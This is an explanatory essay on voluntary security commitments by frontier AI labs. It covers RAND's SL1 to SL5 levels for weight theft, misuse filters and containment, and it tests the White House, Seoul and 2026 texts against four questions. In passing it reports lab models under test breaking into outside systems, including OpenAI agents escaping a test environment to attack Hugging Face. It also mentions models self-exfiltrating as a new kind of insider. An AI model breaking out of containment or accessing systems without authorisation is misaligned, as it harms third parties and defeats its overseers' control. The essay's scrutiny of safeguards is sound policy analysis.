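# Voluntary joint security commitments among the major AI labs: their record, and why they have been thin

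## What a joint security commitment is, and how to tell whether it is thin

A joint security commitment is a promise about security that several AI developers make together, in one shared text. The most important of these developers are the frontier labs, whose models are among the most capable at the time. Seven companies agreed the first major text of this kind with the White House in July 2023. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit through which six large developers cooperate on safety and security, dates from the same month. The early promises dealt mainly with theft and with sharing information about threats. In 2026, labs' own AI systems broke into other organisations' computers, and the labs then added promises about such break-ins. These commitments are all voluntary, and a common complaint is that they are thin, meaning that a lab can sign without taking on much that anyone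 could later hold it to. Whether the complaint is fair depends on what the labs have to protect, and from whom.

### Model weights and who might steal them

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model performs well, and the finished file holds most of what the developer paid for. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND that gave the field its vocabulary, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who steals the weights avoids the cost of training but needs computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). The thief also needs the model's architecture, the layout into which the weights fit. The architecture is a much smaller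 secret that many more people know, and a thief may be able to infer it from the weights.

A lab whose model weights are stolen still has the original but can do nothing about the copy, which the thief can duplicate, sell or post online. RAND counted one known case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly; its references point to a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of AI risks, found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of weights by a hostile intruder as of December 2025. This is limited reassurance, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state operations they knew of had never become public.

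Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, which it set for its more dangerous models, lists a wide range of plausible thieves: hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, the company's own employees, and state programmes that target many organisations (quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). The list leaves out states that target one specific lab, which may have the strongest motive. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) focuses on a lab close to automating AI research itself, whose models a rival government would want either to possess or to disable. Even a state that had caught up with the leading lab would therefore have a reason to break in, since it could still want to disable the lab's models.

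An insider threat is the risk that an employee or contractor steals, leaks or sabotages, and the experts RAND consulted broadly agreed that it is significant. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks the labs' safety practices, pointed out that Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excluded insiders who can request access to the systems that process weights. That exclusion probably covered many employees, and an outsider who hijacks one of their accounts gains the same access. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some held that weights cannot be secure unless the number drops to the low tens, while others thought such a deep cut unnecessary or unworkable.

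### Three different things called security

These documents use "security" to mean three separate jobs, and promising to do one does not commit a lab to the others.

**Weight security** means keeping outsiders and staff from copying a model's weights. A lab can manage this and still lose control of how people use the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* recounts how a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get a working access key to Anthropic's models. They could reach Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, and for roughly two weeks their access to it lacked the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Nobody took any weights, so the episode would not have broken a promise that covered only weight security.

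**Protection against misuse** means stopping people who have ordinary access to a model from doing harm with it, mostly by filtering its inputs and outputs. These filters are separate from the model's weights. For example, the security blog rud.is (2026) notes that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights and that Fable 5, the one for general release, has broader filters, so anyone who stole the Fable 5 weights would also have Mythos 5. Some safeguards are in the weights, because developers train models to refuse certain requests, but Thiergart (2025) explains in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, that a thief can train those refusals out again.

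**Containment** means keeping a lab's own AI systems from reaching computers that nobody authorised them to use. Even if a lab secures its weights and filters its public product well, an agent it is testing may still break into another company's servers, with no thief or malicious customer involved. Security specialists, including Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, have begun to describe such a model as a new kind of insider, but the first version of Thiergart and Tzfati's standard contains no measures specific to it. They expect defences against spies to provide much of the protection. That seems right for a model that tries to copy itself out, because a physical cap on outgoing data would slow the transfer of a file measured in terabytes. It seems less right for a model that attacks someone else's network, because such an attack can take very little data.

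### RAND's five levels

Of the three jobs, only weight security has a common scale, which RAND developed and which runs from SL1 to SL5. RAND interviewed about thirty experts from government, the security industry and the labs, listed 38 ways of stealing weights, and had experts rate how feasible each one was for five classes of attacker. It then placed each defence at the lowest level where an attacker could plausibly use the method that the defence blocks. The attackers' resources below are RAND's rough equivalents, as reprinted in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

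| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited skill, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one insider with far less money and far more access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state services | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state backing |
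| SL5 | The top priorities of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with state backing |

Each level includes everything below it. SL3 requires two independent layers of defence, SL4 four and SL5 eight. Protections against insiders begin only at SL3, so a lab at SL2 has no stated protection against what RAND calls one of the biggest risks at that level. SL5 also requires keeping the weights on a network isolated from the outside world, except when they are being used to serve customers. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that the necessary measures might take about five years to develop.

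The upper levels of the scale are less settled than the table suggests. RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but their views on the higher levels ranged from the claim that SL3 measures would stop anybody to the claim that no system could seriously hinder a top state. The levels describe what a defence of a given strength would probably contain. RAND declined to call them a standard or a compliance regime, and no one issues certificates for meeting them.

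In May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads a cross-industry task force on SL5, estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with some a good deal lower. She added that this was "not publicly stated anywhere". A year later The Attack Surface's *Closing the AI Security Gap*, by Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, put the frontier labs at broadly SL3, with a few SL4-type measures. His evidence for the SL4 measures comes mainly from Anthropic's own risk report, which describes limits on outgoing data and a rule that only approved programs may run. Bearman does not explain how he arrived at SL3 for the rest. Both estimates are informed guesses by people who want stronger security, and no public audit exists to check them against. If they are about right, the labs can probably hold off criminals but could not count on holding off a determined state.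 The task force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to.

### Together, in parallel or alone

A collective commitment is a promise in one shared text that several labs sign or join. The standard example is the White House commitments of 2023, in which sixteen companies eventually made the same eight promises. Each signatory knows what the others have promised because the text is the same for all of them.

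Two labs can make similar promises without making a joint commitment. Suppose each signs an agreement with the same government agency to let it test their models. The agency may have used one template for both, but neither lab has promised the other anything, and neither may know the other's terms. If one agreement lapses, the other remains in force.

A unilateral promise is one that a lab makes by itself. The most important kind is the frontier safety framework, a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards, including security, it will apply when it finds them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with such a policy. All twelve policies covered safeguards on deployed models, and all except that of the Korean company Naver covered weight security, so a company can promise the first without the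 second.

A collective commitment can contain individual ones. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies jointly promised to publish frameworks of this sort, but each company decided what its own framework would contain. Two signatories could therefore keep the promise and have quite different security. When AI Lab Watch compared the frameworks, before Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026, Google DeepMind was recommending RAND levels from SL2 to SL4 depending on a model's capabilities, whereas OpenAI did not specify which attackers its standard was for. One lab's recommendations to the industry do not create a collective commitment, because they do not bind the other labs. For example, according to Zvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's 2026 policy recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive, and it names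 SL4.

A good reason to want a joint commitment is that high security slows research, so a lab that adopts it alone may fall behind. In the versions of their policies that AI Lab Watch compared, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each reserved some freedom to lower their safeguards, or not to adopt them, if competitors went ahead without equivalent ones. A joint commitment could in principle satisfy every lab's condition at once, but only if each lab has some way of knowing that the others are keeping to it. That depends a lot on how the commitment is worded.

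### Four questions to ask of a promise

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, found the wording of the 2023 text often vague. They also found that nobody had set up a mechanism to monitor it, and they noted that voluntary measures carry no penalty for non-compliance. Their criticisms, with a question about timing added, give a simple test:

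1. Is the duty precise?
2. Is there a deadline?
3. Can an outsider verify it?
4. Does anything follow from a breach?

A commitment is thin to the extent that the answers are no.

A duty is precise if two people who knew all the facts would agree on whether the lab had fulfilled it. Naming the attacker helps, but a duty can do that and still be vague about how well the lab must stop them. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard named the attackers at some length, but its aim was to be "highly protected" against most attempts at theft, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* objected that it gave no measurable threshold.

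Deadlines matter more in security than in most fields because the work takes so long. A lab cannot get a shielded building or a redesigned chip in the same month it discovers it needs one. Many frameworks require safeguards when a model crosses some capability threshold, rather than by a set date. This is a kind of deadline, but a weak one, because the lab usually decides for itself whether the model has crossed the threshold.

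Verification is the hardest of the four. Labs have legitimate reasons for not publishing the details of their defences, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, and AI Lab Watch doubts that a company could demonstrate its security level even if it wanted to. But an outside auditor bound to secrecy could inspect the systems and publish only a verdict. A lab's assessment of its own work does not count as verification. Anthropic has published goals for isolating its systems and an account of its progress, but Anthropic itself judged that it had "broadly achieved" one of those goals.

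A group could respond to a breach by fining the member, expelling it, cutting it off from shared information or publishing a finding against it. Damage to a lab's reputation also counts as a consequence, provided someone can find out about the breach.

Two invented promises show the test at work. Here is a strong one:

> By 30 June 2028 each signatory will keep every copy of its most capable model's weights on systems that meet RAND's SL3 benchmark. Each year an independent auditor will try to steal a dummy weight file, using an ordinary researcher's credentials among other means, and publish whether the signatory passed. A signatory that fails and does not pass a retest within 90 days will pay $50 million into a common security fund and lose access to the group's threat reports.

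The duty is fairly precise because it specifies the asset, the attacker and a list of measures. However, RAND never meant its benchmarks as a checklist, and the auditor would have to decide whether an unusual defence was as good as the one listed. The date is explicit, the auditor can check performance without revealing the defences, and a signatory that fails loses money and access. The answer to all four questions is therefore yes. But the promise doesn't cover misuse or containment, so a signatory whose agents attacked a hospital's network would not have broken it.

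And a weak one:

> Signatories recognise the importance of protecting advanced AI systems. They will continue to invest in appropriate security measures and will share best practices where feasible.

It is hard to think of anything a lab could do, short of dismissing its security team, that would clearly break this commitment. The signatory decides what "appropriate" and "feasible" mean, and "continue" suggests that its present spending is enough. The commitment has no deadline, no one to check compliance and no consequence for breaking it. Labs with excellent security and labs with almost none could both sign it in good faith, so signing such a text is poor evidence of how secure a lab is.

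The test measures how firmly a promise binds, but not how much it requires. A pledge to reach SL1 with a deadline, an audit and a penalty would pass all four questions and stop only amateurs. Ambition needs a separate measure, and RAND's scale provides one for weight security. The four answers also depend on each other. An auditor cannot verify a duty that nobody can state, and a penalty cannot be applied if no one can establish a breach, so a vaguely worded promise tends to fail the other questions too.

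## What the labs promised governments

Those four questions apply first to the eight voluntary commitments that seven companies agreed with the Biden administration on 21 July 2023. Only one of the eight deals directly with the theft of model weights. In it, the companies promised to invest in safeguards against hackers and insiders for "proprietary and unreleased model weights". They would treat the weights as core intellectual property, limit access to people whose jobs require it, and keep the weights in "an appropriately secure environment". They would also run a programme to detect insider threats, in line with the protection they gave their most valuable trade secrets.

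Most of this judges a company's security by its own existing practices, so a lab that guards its trade secrets badly can guard its model weights just as badly and still be consistent. The companies did not name an attacker that the safeguards should stop. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, however, Ee and O'Brien recalled that the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US cyberspace ambassador had both warned that adversaries such as China might try to steal the leading labs' models. The government had already briefed the labs about this. RAND's scale of attackers, which could have helped the drafters specify one, was not published until the following year.

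The rule that only people who need access to the weights should have it is the most precise part of the promise. Someone with a list of the people who have access could check whether each of them needs it. But the rule doesn't limit how many people can have access, and the company decides how to organise its work, so a lab where a thousand engineers handle the weights every day could comply.

In another of the eight commitments, each company promised to offer bounties, contests or prizes to outsiders who report weaknesses in its AI systems, or to extend an existing bug bounty programme to cover them. (A bug bounty is a payment to someone who finds a flaw and reports it discreetly.) This is the easiest of the security promises to check, because a bounty scheme has to be public to work. It is also undemanding, because the companies set no minimum reward and the promise applies more to weaknesses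 in the AI systems, such as unsafe behaviour, than to the servers that hold the weights.

The companies also promised to "work toward" sharing information with one another and with governments, through a forum they would set up or join. They could keep that promise by joining a forum, regardless of what they shared there.

### Which models the 2023 promises covered

Where the commitments mentioned particular models, they applied only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The companies' examples of that frontier were GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2. The promise to protect weights therefore did not cover GPT-4 or any other model on the market on the day of the announcement.

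The definition was also lenient toward companies whose models were behind. Suppose the best released model scores 100 on a capability measure, and a signatory whose best model scores 60 trains a new one that scores 80. Under the July wording, the signatory has promised nothing about the new model's weights, even though many thieves would want them.

Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce, joined in September 2023. Their version covered models more powerful than the signatory's own current best, so it includes the 80-point model that the July wording excluded. The two definitions are equivalent for the company in the lead but differ for everyone else. Most of the September group were not building the most capable models of the day, and many of them could have signed the July wording without ever having to do anything under it, which is probably why the scope changed.

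Neither version makes clear what "current" means. If the frontier moves, a model falls outside the July scope as soon as a competitor releases a better one, even though its weights may still be worth stealing. If the frontier stays where it was in 2023, nearly every large model released since is covered. The list of named models suggests a fixed frontier, though the word "current" suggests a moving one. No one was responsible for applying the definition, so nobody seems to have needed an answer.

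The White House announcement called for companies to release weights "only when intended", but Ee and O'Brien pointed out that it gave no details on how a company should decide. Meta, one of the seven, had been publishing the weights of some of its most advanced models for anyone to download. A promise against theft can reasonably leave that choice open, but it then protects a model only for as long as the developer wants. Ee and O'Brien also noted that the companies had not said how the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults, would affect the decision to release it.

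### How long the 2023 promises last

The companies said they intended the commitments to remain in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. That made sense in July 2023, because the White House fact sheet announcing the deal, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, also said that the administration was developing an executive order and would pursue bipartisan legislation.

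President Biden signed the executive order on AI in October 2023, and President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025. In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still described compulsory testing of frontier models as something that proposed bills would introduce. The companies never specified whose regulations would end their promises, or who would decide whether those regulations covered the same issues, so a lab could argue that a state or European law had already released it. The more natural reading is that the 2023 promises still stand, because no comparable federal rules are in force.

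The signatories have not been eager to confirm this. After the November 2024 presidential election, FedScoop asked all sixteen companies (Apple had become the sixteenth that July) whether they planned to stick to the commitments, for its article *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Only some explicitly said yes. Inflection said that its commitments remained, while Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. This silence shows how little effect the duration clause had, though it does not show that any company had abandoned the promises. A company might have had good political reasons not to praise the outgoing president's policy. The companies had made the promises to one administration, and after it left, nobody had a clear interest in checking whether the companies kept them.

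No one could have done much about a bad answer, either. The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* reported in September 2023 that the agreements carried no punishment for companies that failed to follow through. Ee and O'Brien thought it was unclear how much force such promises would have without legislation.

### Seoul: a deadline for publishing a policy

The sixteen companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024 accepted a deadline, which the 2023 signatories had not. Each agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next AI summit, which France hosted in Paris in February 2025.

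The signatories also agreed on what the frameworks should contain. Each company would:

- assess the severe risks that its models might pose, before and during training as well as before deployment;
- set thresholds at which those risks would become intolerable unless it adequately reduced them;
- explain how it would choose and apply safeguards to stay within the thresholds;
- explain what it would do if a model crossed one.

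If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

The Seoul text mentions weight security in two places. The passage on safeguards gives "robust security controls for unreleased model weights" as an example of what a framework might include. The list of current best practices that the signatories affirmed repeats the 2023 headline on cybersecurity and insider threats almost word for word, but omits the explanation that followed it, including the rule that access should depend on a person's job and the comparison with trade secrets. Read on its own, the collective promise about protecting weights became vaguer between 2023 and 2024.

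Each company was meant to supply the detail in its own framework, setting its own thresholds and taking account of advice from others, including its home government, where it thought this appropriate. There is a decent argument for this arrangement, because in May 2024 nobody knew which capabilities should trigger which defences, and a common standard would probably have been only as strict as the least willing of the sixteen companies would accept. Separate frameworks let a cautious lab go further, and outsiders could compare specific policies instead of having only a general shared commitment.

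The Seoul text set a deadline for companies to publish a framework, but none for the security itself. Anyone could check on the opening day of the Paris summit whether a company had published its framework, which makes the publication promise the most precise and verifiable in the text.

The signatories also promised to be publicly transparent about how they were carrying out their frameworks. They exempted information that would increase risk, and commercially sensitive information if the harm of disclosing it would be disproportionate to the benefit to society. They could share more detailed information with trusted parties, including their home governments. These exemptions are reasonable for security, but each company decides what falls under them, and nobody has the right to ask for what it withholds. The companies could also change their approaches if they announced the change publicly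 and gave reasons.

### Separate agreements on government testing

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a testing agreement with the US government's AI safety institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. The agreements would give the government access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service noted that they did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include all the frontier labs. The Trump administration extended the practice on 5 May 2026, when it announced voluntary early-access agreements between several leading developers and the institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026).

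The labs made similar promises separately rather than one promise together. These promises also concern what a model can do if misused, so a lab can hand over every model on time and still store the weights carelessly.

### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that could have turned these separate arrangements into a common one. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is addressed to government agencies and contains no promise by any lab. It gave the agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities, which the director of the NSA would use to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". By the same deadline, the agencies were to work with the developers to design a voluntary framework for reviewing those models.

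A participating developer could ask the government whether a model under development was covered. It could then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and help the government choose those partners. The early access is meant to let the partners use the model to strengthen critical infrastructure before less friendly users could get anything similar. According to EY, an earlier draft had set the period at 90 days. The final wording sets a maximum but no minimum, so a lab could comply by offering the government a single day.

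This part of the order makes government access to a model subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. In context, these requirements seem designed mainly to protect the developer's model while officials have access to it. They do not oblige the lab to improve its own defences at other times. The concern about security during government access is fair, and the Congressional Research Service warned that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers.

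The order also rules out reading this section as authority for compulsory licensing or mandatory clearance before release. The Congressional Research Service noted that a voluntary scheme could fall short if major developers declined to take part, the criteria for covered models were too narrow, or the review was too short to find the risks.

### A framework that only participants can read

Administration staff went through the resulting framework with the industry at the White House on 4 August 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller companies attended, according to Forlini's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that only participating companies would see the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). In September, CBS News' *White House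 framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had finalised the framework in August and still had not published it.

The public therefore knows about the terms only through leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported three security conditions for the 30-day review: the developer would store the model in a high-security environment, keep detailed logs of who gained access to it, and limit employees' access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, took the last condition to mean that a company's own staff would lose some or all use of their newest model while officials examined it.

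If the reports are right, these measures are more concrete than anything on weight security in the 2023 or Seoul texts, because an inspector can read an access log and count the employees who have credentials. They would also address insider threats at a time when a new model is especially valuable to a thief. But they apply to one model for at most a month. Companies had reportedly heard that they should submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. By that stage a lab may have been using the model internally for some time, and a thief could have stolen the weights before the review began.

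The framework's scope is less clear. According to reports that Nolan summarised, covered models are closed-source, state of the art and a risk to national security. A person familiar with the briefing told her that nobody had clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, but this does little harm to weight security because anyone can already download those models' weights.

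Critics have attacked the secrecy from opposing positions. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that the country could not regulate its most important technology with "secret, voluntary rules". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, complained of a "de facto licensing regime" agreed in secret. They could both be right, because a scheme can be formally optional but hard to refuse. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suggested that the labs were probably calculating that resisting would hurt them more than complying. The labs had a recent example from June, when the government used an export control order to shut down access to Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days, then worked with the company on security before the models returned.

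This leverage is the closest thing to a sanction in this history, but it is a poor substitute for one written into an agreement. The government acted under export control powers, and Anthropic had not broken any published commitment. Other labs could learn that officials were willing to intervene, but not which security practices would prevent intervention.

De Mooy's proposed remedy seems sound. For decades the government has published the thresholds at which export controls apply, such as key lengths for encryption, while keeping its methods of assessment classified. It could do the same for AI models. Publishing the conditions a lab must meet would also give outsiders a standard to hold the lab to, while telling a thief little about how any particular lab had met them.

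### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

By September 2026 the labs had a new problem to make promises about. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed cases in which models under test got into systems outside their test environments. On 29 September Trump and executives of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term that Trump that day ordered federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence". The agreement itself takes up one page, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, from a conservative American outlet, quotes most of it. The signatories agreed that every company training and deploying frontier models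 should have four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Robust internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to ensure that the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team to make sure that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
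3. An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors to oversee all this, receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and see that the company fixes what they find.

This is the first of the collective texts to cover containment, but the four layers contain nothing about protecting weights from theft. They list cybersecurity as an area in which a company should monitor its models, meaning attacks that a model might carry out or assist. A company could fulfil all four layers while a foreign intelligence service copied its weights. The labs have not withdrawn their earlier promises on theft, but they did not strengthen them here.

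The sentence on hacking commits a company to implementing controls whose purpose is to ensure that its agents do not hack in unintended ways. If the company had to ensure the outcome itself, one break-in by one agent would seem to be a breach. As written, the company could say after a break-in that it had robust controls and that they had failed on this occasion. The phrase "unintended ways" gives companies further latitude. It presumably refers to what the developer intended, and a developer that gives an agent broad instructions may find it hard to say afterwards what its intentions covered.

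The external auditor is the most important advance on the earlier texts. No lab promised in 2023 or in Seoul to let an outside party examine whether its controls work. However, the test in the Accord is whether controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", which does not show whether they are adequate. If a lab's only containment measure were a filter that blocks agents from a short list of forbidden websites, an auditor could truthfully confirm that the filter was operating as intended while agents used the rest of the internet freely. An auditor needs a standard of adequacy that comes from somewhere other than the company under audit. Business Standard's *US AI accord* observed that the signatories had agreed on neither a common auditor nor a single method of testing. They did agree to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so such a standard may follow.

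Each company chooses its own auditor, whose findings go to the board committee. No company promised to publish the findings or share them with the government or the other signatories. The committee could still matter inside a company, since directors can overrule managers who want to launch on time. Its independence offers less protection at a company such as Meta, where the chief executive controls most of the votes that elect the directors.

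The 2023 commitments were to last until regulation replaced them, but the Accord's signatories commit to its measures whether or not they become law. The companies accept that it may make sense to write the measures into law as the technology develops. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, confirmed that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms offered to the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

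### The dates set in December

The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December 2026, when members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of the six companies, with SpaceX standing in for xAI. The broadcaster CNA and the Russian state agency Sputnik, in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), reported the following dates from the White House statement.

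| Date | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce "a roadmap and timeline" for technical controls that monitor models' alignment and keep them out of systems they should not access |
| 31 January 2027 | Have "minimum internal standards for internal controls" in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance with the Accord |

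The dates are close together and leave little time for delay. Several of the milestones are easy to check, such as whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31. The last row is hedged, so a company whose board committee had not met by the end of January could say that it had aimed to. The White House statement used firmer language for the other three milestones.

These deadlines are mostly for setting up oversight. The companies agreed on a date for hiring an auditor but set none for completing the first assessment. They also set no common date for finishing the controls that would stop an agent from breaking into someone else's network. They promised only to announce a timeline for those controls by 31 December, so a company could meet that deadline by publishing a roadmap that ends in 2029.

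The "minimum internal standards" are harder to interpret. If "minimum" means a minimum that all six companies share, this would be a considerable step, because auditors could judge every company against the same standard. But "internal" suggests that each company may set its own. The auditors are also due a month before the standards. That may do no harm if the auditors help to write the standards, but they would then have to judge a company against rules they had helped to write.

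### The four questions put to each text

The table leaves out the June order, in which no lab promised anything, and the separate testing agreements. It lists the Accord and its December dates together.

| Text | Is the duty precise? | Is there a deadline? | Can an outsider verify it? | Does anything follow from a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Partly. Access by job function and bug bounties are fairly clear; "appropriately secure" is not | No. The promises last until regulation arrives | Bounties, yes. Weight security, no | No |
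| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Yes for publishing a framework. Each company chooses the security in it | Yes for publication (February 2025). No for security | Publication, yes. Whether a company follows its framework, mostly no | No |
| Voluntary review framework, August 2026 | Unpublished. Reported rules on storage, logs and staff access are concrete, but key terms are undefined | Access for up to 30 days before release to partners | Officials may be able to. The public cannot | Nothing made public |
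| Accord on Super Intelligence, September 2026 | Yes for having a team, an auditor and a committee. No for how strong the controls must be | Yes for the team, auditor and standards. The board review is an aim, and the technical controls have no common date | Partly. An auditor whom the company picks, with no duty to publish | No |

The later texts do better than the first on deadlines, and the Accord does better on verification. Nearly all the improvement is in promises to create something visible, such as a policy, a team or a committee. The wording on how well a lab must defend its weights or contain its agents has hardly become firmer since 2023, unless the unpublished framework is stricter than reported.

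The last column hardly changes because the published texts all lack the same mechanisms. None provides for a person or body to check every signatory against the shared wording. The Accord's auditors come closest, but each answers to the company that hired it, and nobody is assigned to compare their findings. The task force has met the companies to agree dates, which is a form of supervision, but the signatories did not give it any right to inspect them.

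These texts don't require any company to tell the government or the other signatories when it falls short. The nearest equivalent is the transparency promise in the Seoul text, which has no schedule or named recipient. The 2023 signatories did promise public reports, but on the capabilities and limits of their models. A lab that discovered an intruder had accessed its model weights could stay silent without breaking any of the published promises.

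The commitments include no fines, forfeited deposits or other penalties, and no procedure for expelling a company, so one that ignored them completely would remain a signatory.

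## Alliances the companies run themselves

An industry body could supply much of what those texts lack by making a security standard a condition of membership, inspecting its members and expelling any that failed, without waiting for a government to act. The Frontier Model Forum is in the best position to do this, since its members are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. So far it has taken on the more modest job of helping its members exchange information, funding research and writing guidance.

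### The Frontier Model Forum

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, days after they had promised the White House to share information through a body they would set up or join. Their joint announcement, which Google published as *Frontier Model Forum*, set three priorities for the first year: identifying best practices, advancing safety research, and creating "trusted, secure mechanisms" for companies, governments and others to share information about AI risks.

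The founders opened membership to companies that develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and are willing to contribute to joint work. They did not say how well an applicant had to protect its model weights. They planned an executive board and a working group to lead the forum, and an advisory board of people from varied backgrounds to help with strategy. The announcement did not assign any of these bodies to check members' security.

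The forum's executive director told a congressional subcommittee in June 2026 that the forum is an "industry-supported non-profit" with a policy against lobbying, registered under section 501(c)(6), the part of the US tax code that covers trade associations (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). A trade association serves its members' common interests, and one that relies on them for money would find it awkward to publish findings against them. But engineers from rival companies probably speak more freely in a body their employers control than they would in front of a regulator.

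Meserole also reported that the forum had allocated more than $10 million to research and evaluations on AI security over nearly three years. RAND put the cost of training GPT-4 at nearly eight times that amount. The forum's total covers security research of all kinds, so it does not show how much went towards protecting weights.

The forum's guidance deals more directly with members' own defences. Meserole told the subcommittee that frontier labs need many of the same controls as any careful organisation, such as layered defences, penetration testing, access limits and continuous monitoring. That is probably right for keeping criminals out, but these controls would not get a lab to SL5 on RAND's scale.

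In a brief on AI agents published on 3 June 2026, the forum pointed out that developers can contain the damage from an agent's unexpected actions by putting fixed limits on the environment it runs in. About six weeks later, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share AI models and code. OpenAI is a founding member of the forum, though the attack does not prove that it had ignored the advice. The forum offers its guidance as recommendations and has no procedure for checking whether members follow them.

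### The information-sharing agreement

In March 2025, twenty months after the forum's launch, all its members signed an agreement to help them share information about threats to frontier AI. The forum had spent the previous year working out the scope and legal protections with the members' experts and lawyers, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It had also run trial briefings. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safety rules) and OpenAI published reports on malicious users, the forum notified researchers working on the same problems at other member companies. Anthropic and OpenAI had to do little extra for these trials, since they were publishing the material anyway.

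The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that could undermine a model's safety or security. Jailbreaks belong here, and so do ways of corrupting the data from which a model learns.
- Threats are attempts to get into a model or manipulate it without permission. A member might share who the attackers seem to be, how they work, or technical traces that would help others spot them.
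- Capabilities of concern are things a model can do that might cause harm on a large scale, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, hacking into computers or acting on its own.

This scope is wide enough to include weight security, misuse and containment. A method for stealing the passwords of staff who handle model weights would count as a threat, and a lab whose agent escaped from a test could report the escape as a finding about hacking or autonomy.

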